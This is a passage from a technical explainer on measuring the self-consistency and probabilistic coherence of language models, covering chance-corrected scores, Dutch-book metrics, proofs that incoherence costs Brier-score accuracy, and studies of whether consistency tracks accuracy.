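Faulty rewriting was the most common cause of false violations. A rule that introduces typing errors turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a different answer to such garbled text is hardly evidence of inconsistency. Whether a rewrite should leave the answer unchanged can also depend on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change the meaning of a question about a building, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a movie review may rightly raise the review's rating.

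The software that compared free-text answers caused other false violations. It sometimes failed to recognize two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent, which accounted for 31% of the false violations in question answering. In a task about how two people are related, "son" and "successor" both correctly described Charles II's relation to Charles I, but the software counted them as a contradiction. A task with three fixed labels had no such problems, which is a good reason to use fixed labels where possible.

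Evaluators can inspect a random sample of violations and report what share are real. They should also inspect some passes, because if a rewording changes the correct answer but the model gives the same answer to both versions, the pair passes even though at least one answer is wrong.

The source of the variants can also make a model look more consistent than it is. GPT-4 helped write the questions on which Fluri and colleagues tested it, so they regard its results as optimistic, since a model may do better on questions in its own style.

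### The noise floor

Language models can give different answers to the same question because they usually pick their words partly at random. To measure how many violations this randomness alone produces, an evaluator can replace the variants with exact repeats of the original question and leave everything else unchanged. There should be as many repeats as variants, since the largest gap among four answers tends to be larger than the gap between two.

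When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times, its answers showed a strong violation 6% of the time, compared with about 30% for four paraphrases. Randomness therefore accounts for up to a fifth of the paraphrase violations, and wording for most of the rest. This split is approximate because random variation can also cancel out an effect of wording.

Their procedure had already removed some of the noise by taking medians. This is sensible for finding a model's typical answer, but users normally get a single answer, and single answers will contradict one another more often. Both models also answered mostly in multiples of 5%. Rounding alone can therefore create a gap of up to 0.05, and a threshold below that would count rounding as inconsistency.

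Repeating only the failed checks takes fewer runs than repeating all of them. Cho and colleagues reran their 99,099 failed checks nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. This approach misses checks that passed the first time by luck, so it can only lower the violation rate.

Repeating the test doesn't remove faulty variants either. Of the violations that evaluators had traced to bad rewriting, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. If the rewriting has changed the correct answer, a model that gets both versions right will be scored as contradicting itself every time. An evaluator who kept only the most reproducible violations would therefore have a larger share of false ones.

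### Correcting for chance

Random yes/no answers pass half of all negation checks but three quarters of all implication checks. To compare pass rates across checks, the evaluator can rescale them:

(C − p)/(1 − p)

Here C is the share of checks the model passes (1 minus its violation rate), and p is the share random answers would pass. The result is 1 for perfect consistency, 0 for a model that does only as well as random answers, and negative for one that does worse. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction for checks on probabilities.

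Suppose a model passes 90% of each of these checks:

| Check | Random pass rate p | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings, ten options | 10% | 0.89 |
| Two wordings, four options | 25% | 0.87 |
| Negation pair, yes/no | 50% | 0.80 |
| One claim implies another | 75% | 0.60 |
| Two claims together imply a third | 87.5% | 0.20 |

For the last check, only one of the eight possible combinations of answers breaks the rule, so random answers would produce a violation rate of 12.5%, and a rate of 10% is close to that.

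Ranking scores also need to be corrected for chance. Comparing every pair among K items can produce 2^(K(K−1)/2) outcomes, of which K! are free of cycles. (Liu and colleagues give the total number of outcomes as 2^K, which is right only for three items.) Random verdicts are therefore free of cycles 75% of the time with three items and 12% with five. Mistral-7B's 95.1% on five-item sets becomes 0.94 after correction, while its 59.9% on swapped pairs becomes 0.20.

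The value of p is based on random answers split evenly between yes and no. A model that ignores the questions and randomly answers yes 10% of the time passes 91% of implication checks, for a corrected score of 0.64. Computing p from the model's own share of yes answers fixes this, because p becomes 91% and the corrected score falls to 0. The same model passes only 18% of checks on negation pairs.

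### Levels for models from 2025 and 2026

Richardson and colleagues built a suite called ProbCT and ran it on 12 base models (pretrained but not trained as chatbots) with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They measure the probability a model gives to a specific next word, such as "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a", rather than asking it questions. They adjust this probability for the number of other words that would also fit, and treat the result as the probability that the model accepts the claim. A model passes a check if its probabilities satisfy the rule better than chance.

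For negation, this means the claim and its negation must fall on opposite sides of 50%. The models met this condition in only 16% to 23% of cases, so they accepted both or rejected both about four times out of five.

Larger models often did worse on implication. The pass rate of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 80% at 270 million parameters to 45% at 12 billion, because the larger versions tended to give the specific claim ("dog") a higher probability than the general one ("mammal"). Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People are more likely to write that a golden retriever is a dog than that it is a mammal, and the scores may partly reflect this habit despite the adjustment.

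*LogiConBench*, a benchmark whose authors submitted it anonymously to a 2026 conference, covers 14 chat and reasoning models, including GPT-5. Its software builds a network of statements linked by implication, equivalence and contradiction, picks two to five of them, works out which combinations of true and false are possible, and translates the statements into English. In one task, the model sees the statements with a true or false label on each and has to say whether the labels lead to a contradiction. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were:

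| Model | Two statements | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 31% |

GPT-4o scored below the 50% expected from a coin flip on both consistent and inconsistent sets. A bias toward one verdict can't explain this, so some of its errors may be answers in the wrong format. In a harder task, the model must list every possible combination of labels. GPT-5, the best model, got the complete list right 34% of the time on average, even with worked examples.

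These scores mostly measure whether a model can detect contradictions between statements presented together. A model could do this very well and still contradict itself when it answers the questions separately, because it never processes its answers together.

The ordering tests in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* come closer to measuring self-contradiction. When ordering three lists of 20 items chronologically, DeepSeek-R1 had inconsistency scores of 3.7%, 9.5% and 1.1%, and OpenAI's o4-mini had 14.7%, 14.7% and 3.7%. Both scored about 1% or less when ordering 20 US cities from east to west and from south to north. Despite its 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B scored between 21% and 63% on the lists and about 75% on the cities.

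## Checking whether stated probabilities cohere

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and its negation 60% as well, its probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 120% instead of 100%. An evaluator can measure how large such a contradiction is and prove the minimum accuracy the model loses because of it, whereas with yes/no answers the evaluator can only count contradictions.

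### Ten rules

Paleka and colleagues test forecasters on ten rules. Below, F(P) is the forecaster's probability for statement P, and F(Q∣P) is the forecaster's probability for Q if P turns out to be true. ¬P is the negation of P, P ∧ Q means that both statements are true, and P ∨ Q means that at least one is.

| Rule | Condition | Constant 50% | o1-mini violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 | passes | 58% |
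| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) | passes | 56% |
| P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | passes | 27% |
| Both and either | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P ∨ Q) + F(P ∧ Q) | passes | 65% |
| Both | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P ∧ Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | passes | 24% |
| Either | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P ∨ Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | passes | 48% |
| Either, split in two | F(P ∨ Q) = F(P) + F(¬P ∧ Q) | fails | 60% |
| Conditional | F(P)F(Q∣P) = F(P ∧ Q) | fails | 41% |
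| Conditional chain | F(P)F(Q∣P)F(R∣P ∧ Q) = F(P ∧ Q ∧ R) | fails | 30% |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P∣Q)F(Q) + F(P∣¬Q)(1 − F(Q)) | passes | 47% |

The last column gives results for o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on questions from prediction markets. GPT-4o combined the original questions into related sets, and a language model checked the sets and removed those that didn't fit the rule. The forecaster then saw each question separately.

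A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules. The conditional rule is harder to satisfy by accident. If a team has a 50% chance of reaching the World Cup final and a 60% chance of winning it once there, its chance of winning the cup must be 30% (0.5 × 0.6). Answering 50% to all three questions breaks the rule. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, violations of the conditional rules also tracked the Brier score most closely.

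### The Dutch book argument

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a classic argument for why probabilities should obey these rules in *La prévision* (1937), which treats probabilities as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives the event a 60% chance should consider $0.60 a fair price to buy or sell the ticket.

Now suppose the forecaster gives both the event and its negation 60%. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket on each and collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor hands back $1 and keeps $0.20. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead. A set of bets that loses the forecaster money in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book.

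The same method works for the conditional rule. Suppose a model gives a team a 50% chance of reaching the final, a 60% chance of winning if it gets there, and a 40% chance of winning the cup, when the rule requires 30%. The bettor needs a conditional ticket, for which the seller returns the money if the team misses the final. The bettor then makes three trades:

- sells a ticket on the team winning the cup, for $0.40
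- buys a conditional ticket on the team winning if it reaches the final, for $0.60
- buys six tenths of a ticket on the team reaching the final, for $0.30

If the team misses the final, the bettor gets the $0.60 back and is left with 0.40 − 0.30 = $0.10. If the team reaches the final, the third trade pays $0.60. If the team then loses the final, the bettor is left with 0.40 − 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.60 = $0.10. If it wins, the bettor also owes $1 on the first ticket and receives $1 on the second, so the profit is still $0.10.

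De Finetti's theorem also includes the converse. If no Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities, then some probability distribution over the possible outcomes fits all of them. A set of probabilities is therefore coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to an event and 10% to its negation, and bets on the event at those odds, will make or lose money depending on whether it happens. A bettor needs to know something about the event to profit from that forecast.

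The guaranteed profit in these tests is hypothetical and measures only how inconsistent a set of answers is. A model's answers may or may not correspond to anything we would call beliefs.

### Four ways to measure incoherence

The bettor's profit depends on how many tickets are traded, so any measure has to fix that number. The simplest choice is to limit the total to one ticket. If an event and its negation are both priced at 0.6, selling half a ticket on each brings in $0.60 and pays out $0.50, for a guaranteed profit of $0.10 per ticket. For any negation pair, the guaranteed profit per ticket is half the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

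Paleka and colleagues use a different scale, the logarithmic arbitrage metric, which is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee against an imaginary bookmaker. The bookmaker changes its prices as the bettor trades, because at fixed prices the bettor could repeat the same bets forever. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

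Against 0.6 and 0.6, the best move is to bring both prices to 0.5. If the event happens, the bettor loses on the first price, since ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains more on the second, since ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The total is 0.041. If the event doesn't happen, the gain and the loss trade places and the total is the same. The general formula for a negation pair is

V = −2 ln[√(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P))]

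A check fails if V is at least 0.01, which is about the value when two paraphrases get answers of 0.5 and 0.6. Answers of 0.6 to both a statement and its negation give a V about four times that threshold. For the conditional rule, the formula compares the product F(P)F(Q∣P) with F(P ∧ Q) as if they were answers to two paraphrases. In the football example these are 0.3 and 0.4, so V is 0.011 and the check narrowly fails.

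Their frequentist metric asks whether chance could explain a discrepancy. Imagine a coherent forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports the share of simulations in which each event happens. Its answers will be slightly off, by amounts that statistics can predict. For negation, the metric is

v = |F(P) + F(¬P) − 1| / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(¬P)(1 − F(¬P)) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. The threshold is 0.129, which the simulating forecaster would exceed about 1% of the time. The pair 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.288. The figure of 400 simulations is a choice that sets how strict the test is, and Paleka and colleagues did not estimate it from any model's actual noise.

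Finally, an evaluator can measure the squared distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent pair. For 0.6 and 0.6, that pair is 0.5 and 0.5, so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

| Answers for P and ¬P | Profit per unit staked | Logarithmic metric | Frequentist metric | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.288 | 0.020 |
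| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four measures are zero for a coherent pair, but they rank incoherent pairs differently. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, so they have the same profit per unit staked and the same squared distance. The logarithmic metric is more than five times as high for the second pair, where the stated 89% implies an 11% chance for the negation, eleven times the model's stated 1%. In many applications, such as estimating the risk of a disaster, confusing 1% with 11% is a much bigger mistake than confusing 50% with 60%.

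The violation rate can depend on the choice of metric. Paleka and colleagues set the thresholds for their two metrics to agree on simple examples, but on questions generated from news articles, o1-mini broke the conditional chain rule 54% of the time by the logarithmic metric and 71% by the frequentist one.

### Why incoherence costs accuracy

If we measure accuracy with the Brier score, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that is more accurate whatever happens.

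The proof treats the two probabilities in a negation pair as the coordinates of a point. The correct answers are (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't. A forecast's summed squared error is its squared distance from the correct point. The coherent forecasts are the points on the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With more events, the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. These form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two coherent forecasts is also a coherent forecast.

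Let q be an incoherent forecast, c the coherent forecast nearest to it, and w the outcome that actually occurs.

1. Every point on the line from c to w is coherent, so none of them is closer to q than c is.
2. The angle at c between the directions to q and to w must therefore be at least 90°. If it were smaller, a short step from c toward w would bring us closer to q. In symbols, (q − c)·(w − c) ≤ 0.
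3. Expanding the squared distance gives |q − w|² = |q − c|² + |c − w|² − 2(q − c)·(w − c). The last term can't reduce the total, so |q − w|² ≥ |q − c|² + |c − w|².

The coherent forecast's error is therefore smaller by at least |q − c|², the squared distance between the two forecasts, and we can show this without knowing w.

If a model assigns 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the summed squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the event happens. If it assigns 0.5 to each, the sum is 0.50. The difference of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two pairs of probabilities. The Brier score is the mean of the two squared errors, so it falls from 0.26 to 0.25.

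*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes how de Finetti, working with squared error, distinguished two senses of coherence. The first is avoiding sure losses in bets, and the second is avoiding forecasts that a rival forecast outscores in every outcome. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues extended the result for the second sense from squared error to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. They proved that under any such rule, an incoherent forecast always has a coherent rival that scores better in every outcome, and a coherent forecast never has such a rival.

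In one example, a forecaster gives an event 95% and a second event, which the first one implies, only 55%. The summed squared error is 0.205 if both events happen, 1.105 if only the second does, and 1.205 if neither does. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both, which has errors of 0.125, 0.625 and 1.125 in the same three cases. It therefore reduces the error by 0.08 if both events or neither happen, and by 0.48 if only the second does.

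This result depends on the score being proper, and absolute error is not: someone who believes 60% has an expected error of 0.48 if they report 60% and 0.47 if they report 65%. Under absolute error, forecasts of 60% for a statement and 60% for its negation have a total error of 1.0 whichever is true, and no coherent pair has a lower total in both cases. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines the separate question of how far the result depends on the score being continuous.

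The logarithmic arbitrage metric measures the same guaranteed improvement under a different proper scoring rule. Changing the probabilities of a statement and its negation from 0.6 each to 0.5 each improves the total logarithmic score by 0.041 in either outcome, which is the bettor's profit.

This is a stronger result than we get for yes/no answers, but the guarantee covers the group of answers, not each one. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to both an event and its negation, and the event happens. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the squared error for the negation from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises it for the event from 0.16 to 0.25. Somebody who only cares about the original question may be better off with the incoherent forecast.

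The extra error that incoherence guarantees can be tiny compared with the errors of coherent forecasts. Giving both an event and its negation 60% guarantees a summed squared error at least 0.02 higher than giving both 50%. Now suppose a model gives the event 90% and its negation 10%, and the event doesn't happen. The summed squared error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, more than three times the 0.52 from giving both 60%, but every measure of incoherence is zero.

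### Checks that leave nothing for other checks to find

Testing one rule at a time can miss contradictions that appear only when we consider more answers together. Suppose a model gives each of three teams a 50% chance of winning the same tournament. An evaluator who checks only pairs of forecasts will find no violation, because any two add up to 100%, but all three add up to 150%.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a way around this, based on representation theorems from decision theory. These theorems prove that behavior satisfies certain conditions if and only if it fits some well-defined objective, such as a probability distribution or a utility function. Ordinary consistency checks rely on the "if" part, which implies that a model that breaks a rule can't be coherent. They lack the "only if" part, which guarantees that a model that satisfies the conditions has passed every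 possible test of that kind of rationality on the same answers.

De Finetti's theorem is the simplest case. The evaluator checks all the answers at once by searching for the best Dutch book, the set of bets at the stated probabilities with the largest guaranteed loss, instead of testing a list of rules. If no set of bets guarantees a loss, the answers are coherent and will pass any other coherence check. Andrews also discusses theorems that provide the same kind of test for choices among goods at given prices and for investments with uncertain payoffs.

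A linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, can find the best Dutch book:

1. List every combination of answers that could be true. In the tournament example there are four possibilities: one of the three teams wins, or another team does.
2. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. In a given possibility, the bet on event i earns bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't.
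3. Choose the bets to make the profit in the worst possibility as large as possible, with the total number of tickets bought and sold limited to one.

In the tournament example, the best plan is to sell a third of a ticket on each team. This brings in $0.50 and pays out at most $0.33, so the guaranteed profit is about $0.167. It follows from the mathematics of linear programs that 0.167 is also the least that the most-changed forecast must move to make the answers coherent. Here, each of the three forecasts has to fall by that amount, from 50% to 33%.

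A profit of zero shows only that the probabilities entered into the program are consistent with each other. Adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it, so models should be compared on the same set of questions. The program also grows quickly with the number of questions, and twenty unrelated yes/no questions already have more than a million possible combinations of answers.

Since a coherent model can still be badly wrong, Andrews proposes this measure as a complement to other ways of evaluating and training models.

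### Dutch books against 15 language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this program to stock returns. They sampled 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. For each one, a model received the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not the company's name, and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in one or more of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. The 14 questions covered every combination of ranges except none and all, and the model answered each question in a separate session. Counting several variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

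In one particularly incoherent case, a model assigned a 40% chance to a return between −1 and 0 and a 38.33% chance to one between 0 and 1. These should add up to the chance of a return between −1 and 1, but the model assigned that range 81.67%. A bettor who bought a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the wide one would make a profit of 0.011 whatever the stock did.

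OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model. The guaranteed profit from betting against it averaged 0.002 per unit staked and reached 0.01 in only 6 of the 100 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199, about a hundred times as high.

Accuracy varied much less, with the models' average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Differences in coherence were much easier to detect than differences in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had a statistically clear difference in coherence, while 32 had one in Brier score.

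A correlation of 0.91 is impressive, but a high one is to be expected here because next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew this and nothing else would have a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The models therefore probably differ more in their ability to turn 60 numbers into a sensible distribution than in their knowledge of the future, and incoherent answers are direct evidence that a model has failed to produce such a distribution. Coherence may be a worse guide to accuracy on questions where models differ in what they know.

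Part of the link is also mathematically inevitable. Removing a guaranteed profit of 0.199 would, on average, require changing at least one of the 14 answers by that much. By the projection argument, this incoherence adds at least 0.003 to Mistral Small's Brier score, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models.

Some of the models had also trained on data from after the dates in question. A model that had memorized what the stocks did would be both accurate and coherent, which could strengthen the correlation. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the sample period, so it doesn't have this problem.

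Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to test what affects coherence:

- **Related questions.** When the model forecast two stocks together, adding questions about joint outcomes raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole baseline. The increase doesn't come only from asking more questions. With the number of questions held fixed, sets with tighter logical links still produced more incoherence.
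- **Information.** Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to start from those frequencies, which it had to count itself, made them much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company.
- **Irrelevant remarks.** Some remarks from the imaginary user increased incoherence by up to an order of magnitude. A gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" and a statement of optimism had the largest effects, but even a mention of having had coffee that morning made a difference.
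- **Repetition.** Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.
- **Asking everything at once.** When all 14 questions appeared in a single prompt, incoherence almost vanished.

Evaluators comparing models should therefore use the same prompt for every model. They should probably also ask each question separately, because a model that sees all 14 questions at once can make its probabilities consistent without forecasting the stock any better.

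The method also works for outcomes nobody can know yet. For single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

### No-arbitrage as a definition of understanding

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) goes further and uses Dutch books to define understanding. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no bettor who combines at most k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε. In the tournament example, the model would pass at k = 2 with ε = 0 but fail at k = 3. The definition limits k because checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for large sets of statements. Any real system can therefore be coherent only up to some level.

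The definition also requires a statement to have the same probability however someone asks about it. Training models to imitate text can lead them to break this rule. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another denies it, and 80% of the text in each author's usual style is by that author, with the rest by the other. A model that imitates the text perfectly will give the claim an 80% chance in one style and 20% in the other. Both predictions of the text are correct, but a bettor could profit by buying a bet on the claim at the lower price and selling it at the higher one.

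Dragonevskiy tested four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median profit within a single question format was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 threshold set in advance for incoherence worth studying. It was almost zero for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but that model gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to most statements, so some of its coherence came from extreme confidence. Its median profit on negation and paraphrase checks was 0.43 out of a maximum of 0.5 for comparisons of mountain heights, and zero for capital cities.

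The training experiments are more informative about accuracy. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions, with and without a penalty for exploitable answers. The penalty cut the median profit on negation pairs from 0.331 to 0.003. But average accuracy fell from 86% to 79% on new facts and from 95% to 70% on questions that required chaining comparisons. Two of the four runs had collapsed. Probing showed that the collapsed models either answered about 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

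Adding a squared-error penalty on statements with known truth values largely fixed this. Over ten runs, the median negation profit was 0.0015 and accuracy on new facts was 85%, against 83% for models trained without either penalty. The squared-error penalty requires gold labels, though.

Dragonevskiy also tried moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on negation pairs and fell from 50% to 47% on pairs that presented the same statement in two ways. This is consistent with the projection result, which guarantees a better Brier score for each pair. The answers in a pair can move closer to the truth on average even when one of them ends up on the wrong side of 50%.

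## How well violation rates track accuracy across models

A forecaster can obey every law of probability and still be wrong about the world. If models rarely do this, the more consistent of two models will usually be the more accurate. Several groups have tested this by comparing models on questions with known answers. Their results range from consistency closely tracking accuracy to more consistent models being less accurate.

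### Language models as forecasters

Paleka and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, testing 15 forecasters built on nine models from 2024: two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They tested six of the models in two ways, once giving only a number and once reasoning in writing first.

The forecasters answered two sets of questions. The first has 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. The second has 1,000 of the questions GPT-4o wrote from news articles, all of which resolved in July and August 2024. Questions taken from news reports tend to resolve yes, so a model also wrote variants with other people or places. A model with internet access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. All the events happened after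 the models' training data ended. For each of the ten rules, the researchers built 200 checks from the market questions and 300 from the news questions, but they ran o1-preview on only 50 per rule because of the cost.

The analysis excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%. This removed at least the smallest Llama model answering without written reasoning, so at most 14 forecasters remained. Including the very bad forecasters would have inflated the correlations.

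The table gives the correlation between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Logarithmic, market | Logarithmic, news | Frequentist, market | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Conditional chain | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
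| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Either, split in two | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Both and either | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Either | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Only the conditional rule, the conditional chain and the rule for "both" have correlations above 0.5 in every column. The correlation for negation, the simplest check and the one evaluators are most likely to use, falls from 0.60 on the market questions to −0.36 on the news questions. By the logarithmic metric, nine of the ten rules have a lower correlation on the news questions than on the market questions. A check that tracks accuracy on one set of questions could easily fail to do so on another.

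For comparison, the researchers correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, below all four combined figures for consistency. The comparison matters because MMLU has an answer key, so someone who can't mark a model's forecasts can still look up its exam results. A consistency score is only useful if it adds information to those results. The MMLU correlations are approximate because the exam scores came from the closest available match to each forecaster.

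The Brier scores are also an imperfect measure of skill. A strong model whose training data ended early may forecast worse than a weaker model with more recent data, and no consistency check would reveal this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, 2026) adds that information from after the forecast date can leak into accuracy tests in many ways, which makes their results hard to trust.

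### How precise the correlations are

The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r from n forecasters is to compute

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3) and convert both results back to correlations. For the conditional rule, r is 0.92 and n is at most 14. This gives z = 1.59 with a margin of 0.59, so the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.97. The link is strong even at the lower end.

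For negation, the interval is 0.10 to 0.86 on the market questions and −0.75 to 0.21 on the news questions. These intervals overlap slightly, so the true correlation could be weakly positive on both sets. The combined logarithmic score has a correlation of 0.49 on the news questions, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.81.

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume 14 independent forecasters, and many of the 14 are the same model with a different prompt. With nine independent forecasters, the interval for the conditional rule would be 0.66 to 0.98. The 0.92 is also the highest of the 40 correlations for single rules, and the highest of many noisy numbers tends to be an overestimate. The 0.71 for the same rule on the news questions may be a better guide to what an evaluator would find on new questions.

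### Making one forecaster more consistent

Paleka and colleagues also changed a forecaster's consistency directly. Their program asks GPT-4o mini a question along with some logically related ones, finds coherent probabilities close to its answers, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The program can repeat this process, and the table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

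| Rule used for correction | Violation rate on that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6%, 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each of the four corrections reduced violations of the rule it targeted, but two made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for negation cut the negation violation rate by almost four fifths, and an evaluator who used only that rate would have chosen one of the two worst forecasters in the table.

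The average over all ten rules tracked accuracy much better, falling in both cases where accuracy improved and rising in both where it got worse. The negation correction, for instance, raised the violation rate on the conditional rule from 88% to 96%. All of these forecasters are variants of a single model, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to include rules that nobody has used to adjust the model.

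*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces a method that detects and repairs contradictions between a model's answers to separate questions as the model answers them. Across 17 models, the method raised the share of consistent question sets by 6.6 percentage points on average and accuracy by 2.8 points. Repairing contradictions can therefore improve accuracy, though not reliably.

### More consistent models that make more mistakes

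*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found the opposite of what a proxy for accuracy needs. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by having each one produce something and then judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. In others, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. Scores are corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect self-consistency.

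They then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Their data covers 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, such as triage. After controlling for accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, they found that more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so a 0.1 increase in self-consistency is associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

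The 440 combinations come from only ten models, and the pattern appears only between models. When the researchers allowed each model its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so knowing that a model is especially consistent about triage doesn't help predict whether it makes more mistakes about triage. The 95% interval is wide, from about −0.5 to 0.8, so a moderate link in either direction is still possible.

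The design of the tests may explain part of the reversal. A model usually passes by confirming that its own output meets the requirement, so a model that approves everything will look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency. The link with medical mistakes also became much weaker without one test, which measures whether a model endorses a correct answer that it has backed with incomplete reasoning. Many of the confirmed mistakes are omissions, such as leaving out a safety warning, so a model that accepts incomplete explanations could score well on this test and badly on the medical cases.

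Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent. They gave eight models four paraphrases of each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how often the answers to different paraphrases meant the same thing. But the results for the eight models suggest a negative relationship. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is −0.47 when accuracy is measured by word overlap with a reference answer, and −0.77 when a trained model scores the similarity between the two answers.

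It's doubtful that either measure captures accuracy well. OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that almost never gave the same answer twice, beat OpenAI's far larger text-davinci-003 on both. TruthfulQA is also an unusual benchmark because larger models in the OPT family did worse on it.

### Consistency in pairwise judgments

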